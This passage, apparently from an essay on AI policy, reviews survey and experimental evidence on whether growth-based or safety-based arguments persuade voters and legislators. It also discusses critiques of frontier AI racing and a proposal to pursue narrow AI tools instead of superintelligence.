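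Optimistic messages have had discouraging results in the few tests that include them. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. Participants read unattributed quotations. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. A quotation from OpenAI's Sam Altman about faster scientific progress did better, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. Voters seem to like the idea of scientific advances more than praise of AI itself, but the quotations differed in too many ways to tell what caused the gap.

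In the summer of 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* reported on focus groups that reacted to scripts as they heard them. Participants did not believe an optimistic script about health, food and the economy. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei did not convince conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. When the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, they reported a "sizable persuasive effect" but gave no figures. Participants in the first round also supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

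The failure of the optimistic script suggests that an argument for safety based on growth would start at a disadvantage with voters who don't believe in the promised abundance. It doesn't prove that such an argument would fail, because the script was an argument against regulation.

An experiment on a different subject gives the critics more direct support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation. An advocate who opens with AI's benefits may therefore reduce the audience's support for rules before asking for them. But the participants were not told that safety would help deliver the benefits, which a growth-based argument adds.

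Other studies ask people to choose between safety and innovation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first than if it put innovation first. The preference was strong in the United States but not statistically significant in China. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that people favored the pro-regulation position on four of six policy trade-offs, by margins of between three to one and seven to one.

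So advocates may not need a growth-based argument to win over the public. They might need one for legislators, since Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety among respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs. But the only experiment on legislators found no such need. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes emails sent in 2021 to about 7,300 American state legislators. Some emphasised economic and international competition, and others emphasised ethics and social effects. Legislators of both parties were equally likely to click or to sign up for a webinar whichever emphasis the email had. Emails that told a story got 30% more engagement than ones that only introduced the organisation.

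Clicking a link doesn't show that someone would vote for a bill, and the researchers sent these emails a year before ChatGPT came out. The evidence on growth-based messages is thin because none of these studies presented people with the same safety law and different reasons for it. A good experiment would do that, then ask whether participants would also support a stricter law. If the growth-based message increased support for the first law but reduced it for the second, the critics would be right.

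### Who sets the pace, and for whom

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety. This encourages its competitors to copy its safety practices, but also to build superintelligence sooner. That may be worthwhile if the practices are good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company that isn't ahead can still influence others, though less powerfully.

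In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, asks why a company should decide the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Anthropic has since gone public and now has shareholders who expect growth.

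The AI Now Institute went further in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, arguing that AI companies were gaining economic and political power while most people saw few of the promised benefits. An argument based on growth can be right about total output but leave out who receives it. A worker who expects to lose a job to AI has little reason to welcome a safety measure just because it makes AI spread faster.

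Amodei takes the problem of distribution more seriously than Andreessen does. In his June essay, he warns that AI could leave the economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. He proposes insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and, if the need for human labour falls permanently, a basic income, which taxes on AI companies could help fund. These proposals would answer part of AI Now's complaint, but they would leave the companies in control of the technology.

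### Abundance from narrow tools

Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute propose a different kind of compatibility, in which people get much of the abundance without anyone building superintelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would forbid that combination, partly through a legal limit on computing power, and encourage tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one such tool. It is extremely capable, but only at one kind of task, and it has helped biologists all over the world.

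The institute made the same offer in an open letter in October 2025. The letter began by saying that innovative AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed American adults and found that nearly three quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved it safe. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters standards as an alternative to a ban, most preferred standards. Many people evidently support a pause even though it isn't their first choice.

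The offer's appeal depends on how much of the abundance requires superintelligence. Suppose that narrow tools cured enough diseases to raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. Bostrom's figure with superintelligence is 1,400 years. On these numbers, someone who counted only people alive today would prefer to stay with tools forever only if launching superintelligence had more than about a 96% chance of killing everyone.

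The case is much stronger if people use tools while they wait for superintelligence. If the tools raised life expectancy to 60 years, about one person in 60 would die each year instead of one in 40. With the risk from superintelligence starting at 20%, another year of waiting would then be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by at least about 1.3 percentage points, compared with two points without the tools. Abundance from tools would reduce the harm from waiting, so someone who wanted a long slowdown would have a good reason to promote it.

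Narrow tools can be dangerous too. A program that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin, so Aguirre's tools would still need testing and safeguards. The boundary between narrow and general systems is also hard to enforce, because a programmer can connect several narrow tools to a general model and let it run them without supervision. Companies build general models because they can sell the same one to a hospital, a bank and a software company. A developer that kept to narrow tools would probably lose customers to one that didn't, so Aguirre's plan depends on governments enforcing a limit on every company, including those in China.
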